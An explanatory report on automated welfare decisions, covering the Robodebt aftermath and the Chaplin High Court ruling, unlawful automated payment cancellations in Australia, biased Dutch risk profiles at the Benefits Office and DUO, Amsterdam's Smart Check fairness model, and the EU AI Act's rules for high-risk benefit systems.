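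In July 2025 the Full Federal Court dismissed Chaplin's appeal by two to one, according to his submissions to the High Court of Australia (2026). Ministers said the ruling confirmed that apportionment was unlawful but that the department had a valid way to recalculate the debts. The High Court unanimously dismissed his further appeal on 17 June 2026. According to its summary, *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026), an official who knows that someone received income but cannot establish when it was earned must count it in the fortnight it was received. Chaplin was left with a debt of $806.16, down from $911.98.

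The High Court's ruling against Chaplin does not justify Robodebt's reasoning. His payslips showed how much he had received and when, so his debt rested on evidence about particular fortnights, which the tax office's annual total for Deanna Amato did not provide. If the court had agreed with Chaplin, people with vague payslips could have kept benefits that others with the same wages had to repay.

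Parliament changed the law before the High Court ruled. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, in force from December 2025, retrospectively validates past uses of apportionment. For new calculations about the years before December 2020, officials must first use evidence of when someone earned the money. If they have none but know the pay period, they apportion the income. They use the method the High Court endorsed, counting income when the person received it, only if they know neither.

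The Act expressly excludes income averaging under Robodebt and lists every version of the scheme. But some people answered Robodebt letters with payslips, and DHS may have apportioned the income shown on those payslips. The Parliamentary Library could not tell whether the exclusion also covers debts calculated that way.

The government argued that recalculating millions of old debts by hand would have cost billions of dollars, and that most sampled cases lacked the records needed to do it. Where officials could recalculate, most debts fell, though the government said the change was small in the vast majority of cases. Anglicare Australia, a welfare charity network, objected that the law denies people proper consideration of their cases. The Australian Council of Social Service wanted the government to waive the outstanding debts instead.

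Waiving the oldest debts seems fairer, because few people can find a payslip from 19 years ago to show that a debt is too high. The Act waives about 1.2 million small debts that officials had not yet finalised, and it raises the general threshold for waiving small debts to $250. It does not restore the six-year limit on debt recovery, although the Royal Commission recommended doing so and an MP tried to add the limit.

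After the High Court ruling, the department's Secretary, Lye (2026), confirmed that people with affected debts can apply for up to $600 for each eligible debt. They have to apply by 29 January 2027, with an extra year in special circumstances, and the Department of Social Services (2026) warns that a payment does not cancel the debt. This time the government went to Parliament, which officials had avoided doing for averaging in 2015, but the resulting law mostly approved what officials had already done.

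### Payments cancelled by an outdated program

Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers must carry out tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Those who repeatedly fail to do so can lose their payment for one week, then two, and after a third penalty the government cancels it. They then go four weeks without income support and must reapply.

Until April 2022, an official had to cancel the payment at that point unless the job seeker showed a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, the person missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but turned up the same afternoon.

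Nobody changed the software after the amendment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the program automatically cancelled a payment when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) believed the amendment reflected existing practice and saw no need for new procedures. This led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people before DEWR paused cancellations in July 2024. After the pause, another 45 people lost payments automatically under a related power.

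Here, unlike under Robodebt's online system, an official looked at each case but answered only one of the two questions the law required. The computer filled in the other by default. There were far fewer cases, but a cancellation took effect at once, whereas a recipient could dispute a Robodebt debt before paying it. The Act also put the burden of proof on job seekers, who had to satisfy the government that they had an excuse.

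The same 2022 law required DEWR's Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility. The department drafted one, but after the Royal Commission reported, the Secretary postponed it to keep it consistent with the general framework for automated decisions planned in response. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that neither framework was in place for job seekers.

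DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. In *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Ombudsman nevertheless judged the remedy unfair because job seekers had to find old information to support further claims over the department's error. Indigenous Australians made up 46% of the people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

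In June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte reported that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the computer system's decisions. The government then set aside $44 million, mostly to pay for human decision-makers but also to fix known faults, according to The Point (2026).

On 19 October 2026 DEWR announced that cancellations would resume a week later. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, replied that the department had not shown how its new process would prevent unfair decisions. The centre said that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in the year before the pause. Wardley (2026), in *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed*, reported that members of the unemployed workers' union in Victoria were joining protests within days of the restart. It is too early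 to know whether the new officials will often decide against cancelling.

### Dutch repayments and checks

Dutch reforms went furthest on how much people had to repay. The government began scaling repayments in late 2019, and parliament then added the hardship clause that the cabinet had refused in 2005. Since 2020, the clause has allowed officials to depart from the rules when applying them would be unfair.

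The Benefits Office cut back its intensive checks after the scandal and began to bring them back in phases from 2025. A check can now do less financial harm, since the parent in the earlier example with a missing €500 would repay €417 instead of €10,000. But if the office again checks some groups more than others, those groups will still spend more time finding documents and waiting for money.

Under a larger planned reform, the government would pay most of the cost of childcare directly to providers. Working parents would get the same percentage regardless of income, so nobody would have to repay an advance because their income had risen. Successive cabinets have delayed the planned start from 2025 to 2029. Asscher's earlier plan for direct payment never took effect.

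The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022 to make selection more visible. An entry can explain what a system does and which data it uses, but parliament has not made registration a general legal duty. The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism has also developed a test that public bodies can use to check their own work for discrimination. The test is also voluntary, so even the bodies where discrimination is most common can choose not to use it.

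### Student grants at DUO

The case of DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, shows why such a test should look at outcomes. Students who lived away from their parents received a higher grant, and some claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to help choose which students to visit. The profile gave more points to students who were young, lived close to their parents or attended vocational education.

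Students with a migration background were more likely to have the characteristics that earned points in the profile, and DUO checked them more often, although the profile did not use nationality or ethnic origin. In 2024 a review by PwC found indirect discrimination, the education minister apologised, and the data protection authority concluded that the selection had been discriminatory. That November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students.

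DUO's scorecard was simpler than the Benefits Office's self-learning model, and people had chosen its criteria. Families differ in how far their children move away, so the distance criterion led to differences in treatment. The criterion had a plausible rationale, since a student who rents a room two streets from her parents may well be sleeping at their house, but DUO did not establish that the difference in treatment was justified. Removing nationality from the Benefits Office's model, as staff did in 2018, could not have ruled out unjustified differences in treatment there either.

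### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In a project called Smart Check, Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model that avoided these mistakes. The city wanted to find social assistance applications that needed a closer look, while investigating fewer people who had done nothing wrong. Journalists at MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project and published their account in 2025.

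The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's background. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and chose an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score, which the Dutch childcare reviewers never could.

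The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The designers responded by giving less weight in the training data to past cases where investigators had found errors by applicants with a non-Western nationality, and more weight to such cases among Western applicants. In tests, this largely removed the difference in wrong flags.

The choice of measure matters, because a model can be fair on one and unfair on another. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 200 of 1,000 foreign applicants have made errors. A model flags half of the incorrect applications and 10% of the correct ones in each group:

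| | Dutch applicants | Foreign applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 90 of 900 correct applications (10%) | 80 of 800 correct applications (10%) |
| Flagged in total | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 90 of 140 (64%) | 80 of 180 (44%) |

People who applied correctly face the same risk in both groups. But the city would investigate more foreign applicants overall, and a flagged Dutch applicant is more likely to be innocent. As long as the groups' error rates differ, the percentages can match in all three rows only if the model never flags a correct application. The city knew those error rates only from earlier investigations, which may have been biased.

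In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on new applications. The bias returned, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It would also have sent more people to investigators, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved attention. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, which had cost about half a million euros.

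A council that represents benefit recipients had opposed Smart Check throughout, partly because the system treated applicants as suspects, an objection that no reweighting could have answered. The pilot showed that a model can pass its fairness tests and then fail them on the next group of applicants. It didn't prove that a fair welfare model is impossible, since a larger or better set of training cases might have given steadier results. Amsterdam found the problem because it kept measuring and had agreed to stop if the results were poor. The Benefits Office had used its model for more than six years before it properly examined the results.

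### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

From then on, developers will have to manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. The public body using the system must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, register it in an EU database, and have trained staff with real authority oversee it. It must also tell people that it is using the system. Someone who receives a significant adverse decision can ask what part the system played in it.

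The Dutch risk model would probably have fallen under these rules, since it learned from past cases and helped determine whether new applicants received their money on time. Robodebt probably would not have, even in an EU country, because the Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as income averaging. DUO's hand-made scorecard might fall outside the Act for the same reason.

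Systems already in use may also have longer to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems meet its requirements.
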